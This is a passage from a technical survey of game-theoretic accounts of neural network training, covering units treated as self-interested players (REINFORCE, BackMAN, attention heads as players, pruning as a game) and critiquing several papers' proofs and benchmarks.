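*Pursuit of a Discriminative Representation for Multiple Subspaces via Sequential Games* (Pai, Psenka and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that determines how whole classes of data relate to one another. Each class lies in its own linear subspace, and the algorithm is given the class of every example. An encoder first chooses a linear map from the data to a representation. A decoder then chooses a linear map back, so that encoding the reconstructed data reproduces the original representation as closely as possible.

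The decoder's payoff depends only on this agreement. The encoder's payoff increases with disagreement and also includes the rate reduction, which is approximately the number of bits one saves by encoding each class separately instead of all of them together. For two equally large classes in a two-dimensional representation, each spread along a line, the rate reduction is zero if both classes lie on the same line and about 0.14 if the lines are perpendicular (with ε = 1 and natural logarithms).

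Pai and colleagues prove that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, and that at any such equilibrium the classes occupy perpendicular subspaces, each with as many dimensions as the class had originally. The examples in each class also spread out almost evenly over their subspace. The theorem requires at least two classes, enough examples to fill each subspace, and a representation with enough dimensions to hold all the subspaces. It also requires that no direction in one class's original subspace be a combination of directions in the others.

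The proof shows that the contest has little influence on this outcome. The decoder can reach the same best level of agreement whatever the encoder's choice, so the encoder only has to maximize the rate reduction. Earlier work had already shown that the rate reduction is highest for perpendicular subspaces. The payoffs also don't determine the individual directions within each subspace, because rotating the whole representation leaves both payoffs unchanged.

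In experiments with three subspaces, the classes separated as the theorem predicts, even with some noise added. The linear version separated the classes only faintly on MNIST, whose images of digits do not lie in linear subspaces. Pai and colleagues also define a more general game for nonlinear encoders and decoders, and report that simple neural networks reached suitable equilibria.

### Payoffs chosen for their equilibria

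For most of these games, the theorems about features cover only linear maps or a single layer. The theorems also depend on the designers choosing payoffs to produce the features they want. Gemp and colleagues started from the equation that defines the principal directions and looked for payoffs whose equilibrium would satisfy it. Pai and colleagues started from a quantity whose maximum was already known to separate classes.

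*Game theory as an engine for large-scale data analysis* (McWilliams, Gemp and Vernade, 2021), by the designers of EigenGame, describes choosing the players' payoffs as mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets the rules of a game so that self-interested play leads to a desired outcome, and calls it a difficult problem in general. PCA is an unusually easy case because the right answer is precisely defined and one can check whether the players have found it. There is no comparable definition of the features a deep network should use to recognize a face or continue a sentence.

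The units of an ordinary network don't receive payoffs of this kind, so EigenGame can't explain why ordinary training produces a particular feature. It is better evidence that a network can be designed with payoffs that give each unit a definite feature where a shared loss would allow several. The approach might extend to deeper networks through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels. *EigenGame Unloaded* cites work from 2021 that connects a form of self-supervised learning to finding the principal directions of a graph, which is the kind of problem the algorithm solved for the Facebook pages. An ordered set of payoffs might therefore fix the axes of such a network's final representation, but the paper tests the game only on fixed data, not as a way to train the network.

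## Neurons that pursue their own reward

EigenGame and similar methods reward each unit for a feature that the designers defined in advance. When nobody can define the right features, it is usually still possible to measure how well the whole network performs, and units could learn from that measure alone. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each unit's output would change the network's error. In most of the methods below, a unit instead receives a single number as its reward and learns by trial and error which outputs increase that reward.

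The idea that neurons pursue their own reward began as a theory of the brain. A. Harry Klopf, who wrote *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), proposed that excitation rewards a neuron and inhibition punishes it. If more excitation arrives soon after the neuron fires, the excitatory connections that made it fire become stronger. If inhibition arrives, the inhibitory connections that were active become stronger instead. In 1985, Andrew Barto studied networks of "self-interested" elements that all receive the same reward. Each element fires at random, with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. A reward makes its latest output more likely for similar inputs, and a penalty makes it less likely. Ronald Williams gave such rules a mathematical basis in 1992 with REINFORCE.

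Two other proposals reward the parts of a network separately. In Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade (1989), each active connection transfers part of its weight to the connections that activated it. In Balduzzi's cortical prediction markets (2014), a neuron's score depends on the reward that follows its spikes and is highest when its weights accurately encode the expected reward. Each neuron also passes incentives back to the neurons that supply its inputs.

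### Why REINFORCE follows the team's gradient

Suppose a unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where a sigmoid function turns the unit's weighted sum into p. For a given input, let R1 be the average reward when the unit outputs 1, and R0 the average reward when it outputs 0. The expected reward is

p · R1 + (1 − p) · R0

The slope of p in the weight wj is p · (1 − p) · sj, where sj is the number that arrives over that connection. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

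p · (1 − p) · (R1 − R0) · sj

The unit can't compute this slope directly, because in any one round it produces only one of its two outputs. The REINFORCE rule, as Chung (2022), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, writes it, uses only the output H that the unit produced and the reward R that followed:

change in wj = α · R · (H − p) · sj

Here α is the step size. The output is 1 with probability p, and the average change is then α · R1 · (1 − p) · sj. The output is 0 with probability 1 − p, and the average change is then −α · R0 · p · sj. Weighting the two changes by their probabilities and adding them gives α · p · (1 − p) · (R1 − R0) · sj, which is α times the slope.

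The rewards R1 and R0 are averages over the other units' possible outputs. Each unit draws its output independently, given its own inputs, so its weights affect the expected reward only through its own p. If all units follow the rule, their average updates together form the gradient of the expected reward. This is still a shared-loss game with the expected reward as its potential, so REINFORCE reduces the information each unit needs without changing the equilibria.

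### Why the noise grows

In a single round, the reward also depends on what the other units did. In a team of N units that each have an input of 1, suppose each unit outputs 1 half the time, adding ½ to the reward, and otherwise outputs 0, subtracting ½. Without the step size, a unit's average update (the signal) is ¼, and the standard deviation of its update (the noise) is ¼ · √(N − 1). The noise is 10 times the signal with 101 units and 100 times with 10,001. Averaging over N − 1 rounds brings the noise down to the size of the signal, so the number of rounds a unit needs grows in proportion to the size of the team.

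Chung illustrates the problem with a town where 99 people each flip a coin to decide their vote for mayor. If the economy does badly, REINFORCE pushes every voter toward switching, including those who voted against the winner. A voter learns something useful only when the other 98 votes split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time, or about 0.8% in a town of 9,999 voters.

Subtracting the expected reward from R reduces the noise without changing the average update. If every reward in the 101-unit example were 10 higher, each update would gain a random term of plus or minus 5, and the subtraction would remove it. But the noise from the other units' choices would remain.

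Related methods have the same difficulty. Weight perturbation adds random noise to every weight and measures how the loss changes, while node perturbation adds noise only to each unit's weighted sum. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) reports that the time to estimate a gradient grows linearly with the number of weights or units perturbed. For echo state networks, a type of recurrent network, *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) finds that the additional variance grows with the square of the network's size under weight perturbation but linearly under node perturbation. A network has far fewer units than weights, which is a practical reason to treat units rather than connections as the players.

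### Payments between units

One remedy is to reward each part of the network for its own contribution. For example, a bucket brigade might have a chain of three connections, each starting with a weight of 1. Whenever a connection is active, it passes a tenth of its weight to the one before it, or out of the network if it is the first. After each success, the environment adds 1 to the last connection's weight.

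After one success, the last weight has risen to 1.9 and the others are still at 1. The middle weight rises to 1.09 after the second success, and the first weight doesn't rise until the third. If the successes continue, all three weights approach 10, where each connection receives as much as it pays. The reward eventually reaches every connection that contributed, but it moves back only one step per success, which is slow in a deep network. A connection also receives money from a successor that is active at the wrong moments, until that successor has paid away its weight.

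In 2018, Ohsawa and colleagues had units auction their outputs to the units of the next layer. In *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* (2023), Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues quote accuracies of 98.64% on MNIST and 60.16% on CIFAR-10 for this approach, compared with 99.10% and 71.24% for backpropagation. They caution that the comparison may be unfair because the methods make different assumptions about what a unit can observe and do.

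### Attention from the next layer

A unit's reward can also come from its weights. In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) rewarded each hidden unit with the change in the length of its outgoing weight vector. The next layer strengthens its connections to a unit whose output is useful, so the length of this vector indicates how useful the unit is. Networks learned much faster this way than with REINFORCE, but slightly slower than with backpropagation.

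Soltani Moakhar and colleagues use the length itself as the payoff, call it attention, and work out each unit's best response instead of having the unit discover it by trial and error. Suppose a unit's output for one example is a, its outgoing weights are 1 and 3, and the two units that receive its output are about to change those weights by 0.01 · a and −0.02 · a. The squared length of the outgoing vector will then be

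(1 + 0.01 · a)² + (3 − 0.02 · a)² ≈ 10 − 0.1 · a

The unit therefore gains by lowering its output. The coefficient −0.1 is twice the sum 1 · 0.01 + 3 · (−0.02), which multiplies each receiving unit's signal by the weight leading to it. Backpropagation computes a sum of the same form. Units in the last layer have no outgoing weights, so their payoff is the negative of the network's loss.

The resulting algorithm, BackMAN, differs from backpropagation only in that each unit rescales its signal before passing it back. Each unit may change its incoming weight vector by at most a length α per round, and it rescales its signal so that the change has exactly this length. Units with large errors therefore have less influence on earlier layers than they would under backpropagation. If every scaling factor equals 1, BackMAN is ordinary gradient descent.

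Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that as α approaches zero, each unit's best response to the others approaches its BackMAN update. The theorem requires piecewise linear activation functions, such as the rectifier, with no unit exactly at a point where the function's slope changes. It also assumes that a unit's own update has no effect on the signals it receives from the next layer, an effect the researchers argue is marginal in a wide layer.

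The Nash equilibrium in this theorem is a set of updates for one round of training, so it doesn't describe the features of the trained network. With a fixed α, the weights never even come to rest, because every unit moves the full distance each round. The theorem also assumes that units are greedy and consider only the immediate effect on their payoff. In the two-unit chain, the second unit's best response is w2 = 1/w1. A far-sighted first unit would keep w1 close to zero, because the second unit would then need an enormous weight to compensate, and that weight is the first unit's payoff. (This example is not in the paper.)

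Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested BackMAN on three image datasets. The MNIST network had four hidden layers of 2,000 units. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network, and ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network. Feedback alignment replaces the weights in the backward pass with fixed random ones.

| Dataset and network | Backpropagation | BackMAN | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.10% | 98.93% | 95.15% |
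| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 71.24% | 66.27% | 53.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 91.33% | 63.79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.61% | 63.00% | 30.54% |

BackMAN is nearly as accurate as backpropagation on the easier tasks but more than 12 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100, and each pass takes about twice as long. On MNIST, it was more accurate than backpropagation in fully connected networks with more than six hidden layers, possibly because rescaling keeps the signals from vanishing or exploding. On CIFAR-100, a deeper residual network was again less accurate with BackMAN.

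BackMAN did outperform backpropagation in a test of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills as a network learns new ones. The network learned to tell apart the two digits in each of five pairs, one pair after another. Its final accuracy across all five tasks, averaged over 100 random seeds, was 75.93% with BackMAN and 73.47% with backpropagation. BackMAN led by 69.29% to 59.41% on the first pair but trailed by 86.65% to 93.39% on the last. Part of its advantage may therefore come from learning each new task less thoroughly and so overwriting less of the old ones.

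These results show that private payoffs can reproduce most of what backpropagation does. But BackMAN still starts from the exact slope of the loss and passes signals backward through the same weights, so the results don't show that a network can learn without gradients.

### Exploring together

Chung's 2022 report keeps the common reward but changes how the units explore. In his analogy of a town election, voters could first announce their intentions, and those in the minority could then switch to the majority's choice. Nearly everyone would then have voted for the winner, so nearly everyone would learn the right lesson from the economy's later performance.

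Coordination helps most when a reward requires several units to change together. Suppose two units earn a reward only when both output 1, and each does so 1% of the time. If they act independently, they receive the reward about once in 10,000 rounds. If a strong connection makes them always act alike, they receive it about once in 100. When both units always output 0, they are at a Nash equilibrium because neither can earn the reward by changing its output alone, much like the hunters who both pursue hares.

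Chung adds connections between the hidden units of a layer. The units first draw outputs independently, then redraw them 25 times, each time taking the others' latest outputs into account. After the reward arrives, the connection between units i and j changes by

α · c · (R − expected R) · Hi · Hj

where c sets the strength of the connections. Two units that were both active before an unusually good reward become more likely to be active together again.

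The test task was a multiplexer, in which four of 20 binary inputs specify which of the other 16 the network must output. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 128 units. Chung reports average rewards, not accuracies. At every size, his method learned faster during the first million trials than both REINFORCE and a form of backpropagation that ignores the random step when computing slopes. Its final reward was similar to theirs. A second version, which treats the layer as a recurrent network and redraws the outputs only twice, learned more slowly but had the highest final reward at every size.

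The advantage over backpropagation is less impressive partly because drawing the hidden activity 25 times takes about 25 times as much computation as drawing it once. Chung also tuned c for each network size but used the same untuned step size for every method. He expects networks with several hidden layers to need further changes to match backpropagation's speed, because his connections coordinate only units within a layer.

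### Inferring the reward from the activity

All these methods start with a reward and train a network to increase it. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, work in the opposite direction. They treat each neuron as an agent that decides whether to fire, and assume that all neurons share a reward that depends on the state of the whole network. The neurons maximize

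average reward − λ · (total coding cost)

The coding cost is the sum, over all neurons, of the information each neuron's response carries about its inputs. The neurons take turns improving their response rules, and every improvement raises their common objective, so that objective is a potential for their game.

Given recordings of such a network, one can ask which reward would make its activity optimal. Because of the coding cost, this question generally has a unique answer. For a network without external input, the reward of a state is, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

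Σi log [ p(neuron i's response, given the others) / p(neuron i's response) ]

Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and do the same thing 90% of the time. The sum is 2 · log(0.9/0.5), or about 1.18, when they agree and 2 · log(0.1/0.5), or about −3.22, when they disagree. One would infer that the network's function is to make the two neurons agree.

In one simulation, eight neurons learned to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for another. This goal was hard to guess from the neurons' individual responses but clear from the inferred reward. Chalk and colleagues argue that a network's function stays the same when its circumstances change, so the inferred reward should predict how the neurons will adapt if some of them die or the inputs change.

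The framework also predicts features of neural codes. Seven simulated neurons had to report whether at least four of seven pixels were on. At first all seven responded in the same way. When the pixels were on less often, the best code had two types of neuron with different responses and firing rates. Neurons with a common payoff can therefore take different roles, though the payoff doesn't determine which neuron takes which. In another simulation, 12 neurons in a ring received a reward when exactly four neighbors were active. They developed excitatory connections to nearby neurons and inhibitory connections to distant ones, and a single hill of activity drifted around the ring. The theory predicts that removing the long-range connections would produce two uncoordinated hills.

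All of these tests used simulated networks of at most 12 neurons, whose true reward was known. The number of possible states doubles with every added neuron, so larger networks require assumptions about the form of the reward. One such assumption, that the reward in the ring depended only on the number of active neurons, gave a reasonable fit to the true reward but failed to predict how the responses would change under a higher coding cost. The method also assumes that the network is exactly optimal, which real circuits may not be.

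### The case against a global loss

Ott (2020), in *Giving Up Control: Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objects to giving neurons any common objective. He argues that intelligence emerges from neurons that follow local rules and compete for resources, and that minimizing a global loss produces only "the appearance of intelligence without understanding." As evidence, he says that networks trained this way lack common sense, fail to transfer knowledge and are easily fooled by small changes to an image. He concludes that deeper models and larger datasets are unlikely to lead to human-level intelligence.

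Ott's units still receive a reward for the task, but they can also earn local rewards for being active, for keeping the layer's activity sparse, for predicting which units will fire next and for being neither always active nor always silent. He tested them on CartPole, a simulation in which the network balances a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the average number of attempts, up to a limit of 20,000, that the networks needed to reach a target score.

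| Rewards | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Task and local | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |

The local rewards clearly helped, and more so in deeper networks, where a common reward gives the least information about any single unit. But Ott did not compare his networks with one trained by backpropagation, and each of his "neurons" was itself a deep network. The experiment supports adding local rewards to a common reward, but not his broader claim about global losses.

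Large models have since developed in ways that go against his forecast. Later in 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, trained to minimize a single loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text. GPT-3 could perform many new tasks from a few examples in its input, without changing its weights, which is a form of the transfer that Ott thought such networks lacked. Developers have continued to improve language models by enlarging the networks and their training data, and still train them by backpropagating a global loss. Many also use rewards in later stages of training, but there the whole model is usually the agent, and backpropagation divides the credit among its units.

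This record doesn't settle how brains learn. *One Forward is Enough for Neural Network Training via Likelihood Ratio Method* (2023) notes that there is no evidence that biological neurons rely on backpropagation. Good performance also doesn't prove that a model understands anything, which was part of Ott's complaint.

### The size such methods reach

Networks trained from random weights using only a single number, with no backward pass, remain small. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) reports experiments from his 2023 master's thesis on a network with 100 hidden units and about 80,000 weights. Each update adds random noise to all the weights at once. If the loss falls, the weights move in the direction of the noise, and if it rises, they move the opposite way.

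The network reached about 97% accuracy, close to the 97.5–98% that backpropagation reached early in training. But it needed about 450,000 updates with batches of at least 4,000 images, equivalent to 30,000 or more passes through the training data. After ten passes, its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 97.4% for backpropagation. With five hidden layers, accuracy after ten passes was 73.1%, and it didn't match backpropagation even with longer training.

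Larger networks need either more information than a single reward provides or a better starting point. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) combines a local Hebbian rule with a global signal. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the combined method reached 53.7% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for backpropagation in the same network and 26.1% for an earlier Hebbian method.

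Single-number rewards can also adjust language models after pretraining. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), each round creates many copies of a pretrained model with random noise in their weights, scores every copy, and combines the noise in proportion to the scores. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyzes a less resource-intensive version that builds the noise for each weight matrix from a small number of vectors. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, using the fewest vectors increases the variance factor by only about 0.4%. These methods score whole sets of weights, so the units don't act as separate players.

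*NeuroMAS* (2026) returns to Barto's arrangement with much larger players. It connects language models like units in a neural network, and each one passes text to the next. All of them receive the same final reward, and each uses REINFORCE to update its own small set of trainable weights. The shared reward is therefore needed only to assign credit among the language models, since gradients assign it within each one.

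## Redundant heads, shortcuts and pruning as outcomes of a game

The methods in the previous section train a network by giving its units their own rewards. Other researchers use games to explain faults in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, such as attention heads that duplicate one another or features that work only on the training data. These explanations rely on externalities, which can leave the players at an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another possible outcome. Players that share a single loss create no externalities, so each explanation has to give them private payoffs.

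None of the three main papers appears to have been peer reviewed. Two are labeled "preprint", and the third lists no journal or conference. There seem to be no replications or critiques of them on arXiv, the online archive where all three appeared. The worked examples and counterexamples below are independent checks and do not come from the papers.

### Attention heads as players

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a relevance score for each earlier token, averages information from those tokens using the scores as weights, and multiplies the result by its own output matrix. The layer then adds the products of all its heads to the token's list.

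Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, treat each head as a player whose action is its weights θi. Its cost is

πi · (cross-entropy) + (α/2) · (length of θi)²

The shares πi are positive and add up to 1, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Their first theorem states that this is a weighted potential game with the potential

cross-entropy + (α/2) · Σi (length of θi)² / πi

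The slope of a head's cost in its own weights is πi times the slope of the potential, so a small step down the slope of any head's cost also lowers the potential. Gradient descent with small enough steps brings the slopes towards zero. Chakrabarti and Balachundar call any point where all the slopes are zero a first-order Nash equilibrium. This is the same as a critical point of the potential, so it can be a saddle.

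Ordinary training does not determine the shares, which affect only how one describes the weight decay. With 16 heads and equal shares, the weight decay in the potential is 16 times that in each head's own cost, so training with a decay rate of 0.16 is this game with α = 0.01.

### A price that depends on the yardstick

Since the heads agree about the cross-entropy, duplication can be inefficient only by some other standard. Chakrabarti and Balachundar judge equilibria by a social cost:

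cross-entropy + βR · (redundancy among the heads) + βC · (information the heads carry about the input)

They define the price of anarchy in terms of this social cost, not the heads' own costs.

An example shows how much the price of anarchy depends on the added terms. Two heads contribute nonnegative amounts a and b to an output with a target of 1, and their shared loss is 1 + (a + b − 1)². Every pair with a + b = 1 is an equilibrium with the lowest possible loss, so the price of anarchy is 1. If we judge the result by this loss plus an overlap penalty of r · a · b, but leave the heads' payoffs unchanged, the total is 1 + r/4 at (0.5, 0.5) and still 1 at (1, 0). The price of anarchy is therefore 1.5 if r is 2 and 11 if r is 40, although the heads and their equilibria are the same in both cases.

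Economists correct an externality with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a player for the harm it does to others. If we add this tax to both heads' losses in the example with r = 2, (0.5, 0.5) is no longer an equilibrium. The worst equilibrium is now (1/3, 1/3), and the price of anarchy falls to 1.33. The taxed loss is again a single function, and minimizing it directly gives (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The paper measures redundancy as the dependence among the heads' outputs that remains once the input is known. In an ordinary transformer, the input determines every head's output exactly, apart from random dropout during training, so no dependence remains and the measure is zero even for two identical heads.

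### The interaction matrix and the bound

In practice, Chakrabarti and Balachundar replace this measure with a matrix G that has one entry for each pair of heads:

Gij = ωij · ρij

Here ωij is the cosine similarity of the two heads' output matrices, and ρij is the cosine similarity of the gradients that backpropagation sends to them. The interaction strength Γ is the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of G. If there are only two heads, with ω = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, then G12 is 0.2 and Γ is about 0.28.

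Neither factor depends directly on what a head reads from the text. Two heads that compute the same result but write it in perpendicular directions have ω = 0, so G does not reflect the duplication.

The main theorem concerns a second game, in which the heads pay taxes for redundancy and for the information they carry. If Γ² < α/L, then

price of anarchy ≤ (1 + βR + βC) / (1 − (L/α) · Γ²)

where L limits how quickly the slopes of the loss can change. If βR and βC are both 0.1 and (L/α) · Γ² is 0.25, the bound is 1.6. It grows without limit as Γ² approaches α/L, and beyond that point the theorem gives no bound. For the untaxed game, which represents ordinary training, the paper describes the inefficiency as potentially unbounded but does not prove that it is large.

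The proof needs a change in one head to affect the slopes of another by at most L · |Gij|, but the theorem's statement omits this assumption. It can fail in a very small model. Suppose two heads each output 1, and their output matrices add (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the scores of two possible answers. The matrices are perpendicular, so G12 is zero, and so is the bound. Yet if the first head's weight on the first answer rises by a small ε, the slope of the cross-entropy in the second head's weight on that answer changes by ε/4. The heads interact because the loss depends on the sum of their contributions to the scores.

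Two later steps also have gaps. One bounds the taxes by a sum that includes (βR + βC) times the social cost of the equilibrium, but the next inequality omits that term. Restoring it changes the denominator to 1 − βR − βC − (L/α) · Γ² and raises the bound in the example from 1.6 to about 2.2. The other step requires the taxes to cover the full costs of redundancy and information, but the stated condition is only that they do not exceed those costs.

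The link to hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, is weaker still. Chakrabarti and Balachundar count a prediction as a hallucination if its total variation distance from the true probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at least δ. They prove that the probability of a hallucination is at most the social cost divided by 2δ². But they first derive the same bound with cross-entropy alone, then add the redundancy and information terms, which can only loosen it. Ordinary training already minimizes cross-entropy, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that penalizing redundancy would reduce hallucination.

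### Training with a tax on overlap

GAME-LoRA implements the taxes as training penalties. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a trained model's weights and trains small additional matrices. Chakrabarti and Balachundar applied it to the attention weights in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 494 million weights, and trained on 20 million tokens. They added two penalties at layer 19. The first, −log det(G + 0.01 · I), where I is the identity matrix, grows as the heads become more strongly coupled. The second comes from Barlow Twins, a method for learning without labels, and acts on the correlations between individual features of different heads. Nash-MTL, a bargaining procedure, combines the two penalties with the ordinary loss.

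The table gives average relative changes from LoRA trained on cross-entropy alone. CAD, which contrasts the model's predictions with and without the context, and activation decoding both act only when the model generates text. The disagreement penalty rewards heads for having different outputs.

| Method | Six hallucination scores | Knowledge scores |
|---|---|---|
| GAME-LoRA | +8.0% | −0.1% |
| CAD | +4.5% | +0.4% |
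| Maximizing entropy | +1.8% | −4.2% |
| Disagreement penalty | +1.5% | −0.6% |
| Activation decoding | +1.5% | −2.8% |
| Barlow Twins penalty alone | +5.1% | −1.2% |
| Log-determinant penalty alone | +1.7% | +4.9% |

GAME-LoRA has the largest gain on the hallucination benchmarks, with almost no loss of knowledge. But three scores from one benchmark, HaluEval, account for more than four fifths of the gain. In HaluEval's standard form, the task is to judge whether a given answer contains a hallucination, so guessing is right about half the time. The baseline's three scores were between 37.6% and 45.8%, and GAME-LoRA's were between 44.5% and 50.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from scores that started below chance and rose no higher than chance.

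The gains on MemoTrap and the two TruthfulQA scores were about one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of a single score (about 1.5 points with 1,024 questions per benchmark). Chakrabarti and Balachundar report averages over three seeds in the main table, but their appendix gives a single seed, 42, for the evaluations. They also chose each method's settings by comparing hallucination and knowledge scores across about 20 trials, and they don't mention using separate benchmarks for this. In a preliminary test on a model with 3 billion weights, GAME-LoRA raised one HaluEval score by 13.5% and lowered two knowledge scores by about 2%.

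To connect these results to the theorem, Chakrabarti and Balachundar fitted the change in hallucination during training to a formula containing 1/(1 − c · Γ). The fit explained about half the variation (R² = 0.53, p < 0.05). However, the theorem contains Γ² instead of Γ, and the constant c comes from the fit rather than a measurement of L. Because c · Γ stayed near 0.2, the fitted curve is nearly straight over a modest range of Γ, so almost any theory in which hallucination rises with coupling would fit about as well. A fit to training runs also shows only a correlation, although they call Γ a "causal predictor".

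### Decorrelation or coalitions

Penalizing correlation between heads, without a game, might produce the same results. The Barlow Twins penalty alone achieved nearly two thirds of the gain, although the disagreement penalty, which also makes heads differ, achieved much less.

The Barlow Twins penalty is also an odd way to discourage redundancy, because it is zero only if all the heads compute the same features. For every pair of heads, it pushes the correlation between matching features towards 1 and the correlation between different features towards 0. Chakrabarti and Balachundar say that heads need a common set of features, because otherwise they could hide their duplication by rotating their outputs. But for standardized features that are uncorrelated within each head, a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared correlations between two heads, so a penalty that pushed every correlation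 towards 0 would still penalize the duplicates. When Chakrabarti and Balachundar tried that penalty, the hallucination scores were 3% to 5% worse, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that redundant heads cause hallucination.

Their main reply is that coupling changes selectively. After training, they sorted the heads of layer 19 into four groups, or coalitions. Coupling between heads in the same coalition had risen by 0.010 on average, while coupling between other pairs had hardly changed (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶). A penalty that simply weakened all connections would not produce this pattern.

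The test is partly circular, however, because the coalitions come from the final G. Suppose every pair starts with the same coupling, and chance raises half of them by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01. Anyone who then groups heads by their final coupling will tend to find that coupling rose within the groups. Fixing the groups before training, or finding them in one run and testing them in another, would avoid the problem. (The comparison covers 91 pairs, which is the number among 14 heads, while the paper gives the layer 16 heads, or 120 pairs.)

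The reply is also a problem for the theorem, because stronger positive coupling within coalitions raises Γ unless coupling falls enough elsewhere, and a higher Γ loosens the bound. If the model improves because of the coalitions, the theorem's mechanism does not explain the improvement.

### Neurons that leave the network

Pruning removes weights or neurons from a network to make it smaller. Shah and Khan (2025), in *Pruning as a Game*, describe it as the result of neurons deciding whether to take part. Each player is a group of weights θi, which in their experiment belongs to one neuron, and its action is a participation level si between 0 and 1 that multiplies those weights. Its payoff is

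α · si · (∇i · θi) − β · |θi|² · si² − γ · si − η · si · Σj sj · (θi · θj)

where ∇i is the gradient of the loss in the group's weights and the sum runs over the other players. The first term is meant to reward useful neurons. The others charge for large weights, for taking part at all and for resembling other participants. If the gradient and the other players' levels stay fixed, the best response is

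si = [α · (∇i · θi) − γ − η · Σj sj · (θi · θj)] / (2β · |θi|²)

or the nearest permitted level if this is outside the range from 0 to 1. For a neuron with a benefit of 0.5, a participation charge of 0.1, an overlap charge of 0.2 and β · |θi|² = 0.5, the best level is 0.2. If the overlap charge rises to 0.4, the neuron's best response is to leave.

The benefit, as printed, has the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron has a single weight w, full participation and the loss (w − 1)². At w = 0.5, the gradient is −1 and the benefit is −0.5 · α, even though a larger weight would reduce the loss. The benefit rises to 4 · α at w = 2, where the weight should be smaller.

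The weights follow the gradient of the loss, so the whole system can rest only where that gradient is zero. Every neuron's benefit is then zero too, even with the sign reversed, while participation itself is still penalized. In the experiments, which used no penalty for overlap, the only equilibria of the full game are therefore networks in which no neuron participates. Which neurons survive in practice must depend on when training stops and how quickly participation falls.

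Shah and Khan tested the method on MNIST with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), they removed every neuron whose participation was below 0.01. With mild costs, this removed no neurons. The table shows the results for stronger settings.

| Costs | Test accuracy | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, γ = 0 | 96.64% | 768 |
| β = 0.5, γ = 0 | 91.15% | 37 |
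| β = 0.001, γ = 0.1 | 89.57% | 13 |
| β = 0.05, γ = 0.05 | 91.54% | 15 |

With 15 hidden neurons, the pruned network can reach 91.54% accuracy on MNIST, about five percentage points below the unpruned network. A classifier with no hidden layer typically reaches about 92%. Shah and Khan discuss how their method compares with other pruning methods but give no numbers for the comparison.

The experiments also don't test whether redundant neurons drive each other out, because they omit the overlap charge and keep only two standard penalties on the participation levels. As with the exact zeros from regret matching, it is unclear what the game adds to the penalties.

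Shah and Khan cite the final participation levels as further evidence, since they clustered near 0 and 1 in the pruned networks. They argue that intermediate levels are unstable because they are not best responses, but their own formula routinely gives intermediate best responses, as in the example above. Participation also doesn't measure a neuron's contribution very well, since halving si and doubling θi leaves the network's output unchanged.

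### Shortcuts as a public-goods problem

In a public-goods game, each player can pay for something that benefits everyone. Zaitseva, Tomilov and Gusarova (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training*, use one to explain why networks learn shortcuts. The players are the N neurons of a layer. A neuron can "compose", which means learning a reusable part such as redness, or take a "detour" by learning a pattern specific to the training data, such as a red car. If k neurons compose, each neuron receives

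κ · k/N − (c if it composes)

With N = 10, κ = 5 and c = 1, a neuron that composes loses 1 and gains only 0.5, while each of the other nine also gains 0.5. Every neuron therefore does best by taking the detour, and all of them end up with 0. If all ten composed, each would end up with 4.

Zaitseva and colleagues assume these payoffs rather than measure them. They describe a neuron's payoff as its contribution to reducing the loss, but backpropagation gives every neuron the full effect of its weights on the loss, not a tenth of it. If each neuron in the example received the layer's total payoff, it would gain κ − c = 4 by composing, and there would be no dilemma. A network can still learn shortcuts under a shared loss, as with gradient starvation, because the training loss does not measure performance on new kinds of data. The resulting failures affect whoever uses the network later, not the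 other neurons.

They derive a training method called gradient dropout from this model. Unlike ordinary dropout, it leaves every neuron on and sets the gradient of each to zero with probability 1 − p. They concede that this does not change the equilibrium of a single round. But they argue that a neuron that happens to compose may keep doing so while it receives no gradient, which gives others time to start composing, until enough of them do for it to benefit them all.

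The payoff formula has no such tipping point. A neuron that switches from composing to the detour gains c − κ/N, or 0.5 in the example, however many others compose. The paper puts the tipping point at a composing share of c · N/κ, but this is 2 in the example and exceeds 1 whenever there is a dilemma. According to the paper, the code for the accompanying simulation uses c/κ instead, or 0.2. A stag hunt, which does have a tipping point, would fit the argument better.

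Zaitseva and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 150 neurons on ten tabular datasets and tested them with noise added to the inputs. The results were mixed:

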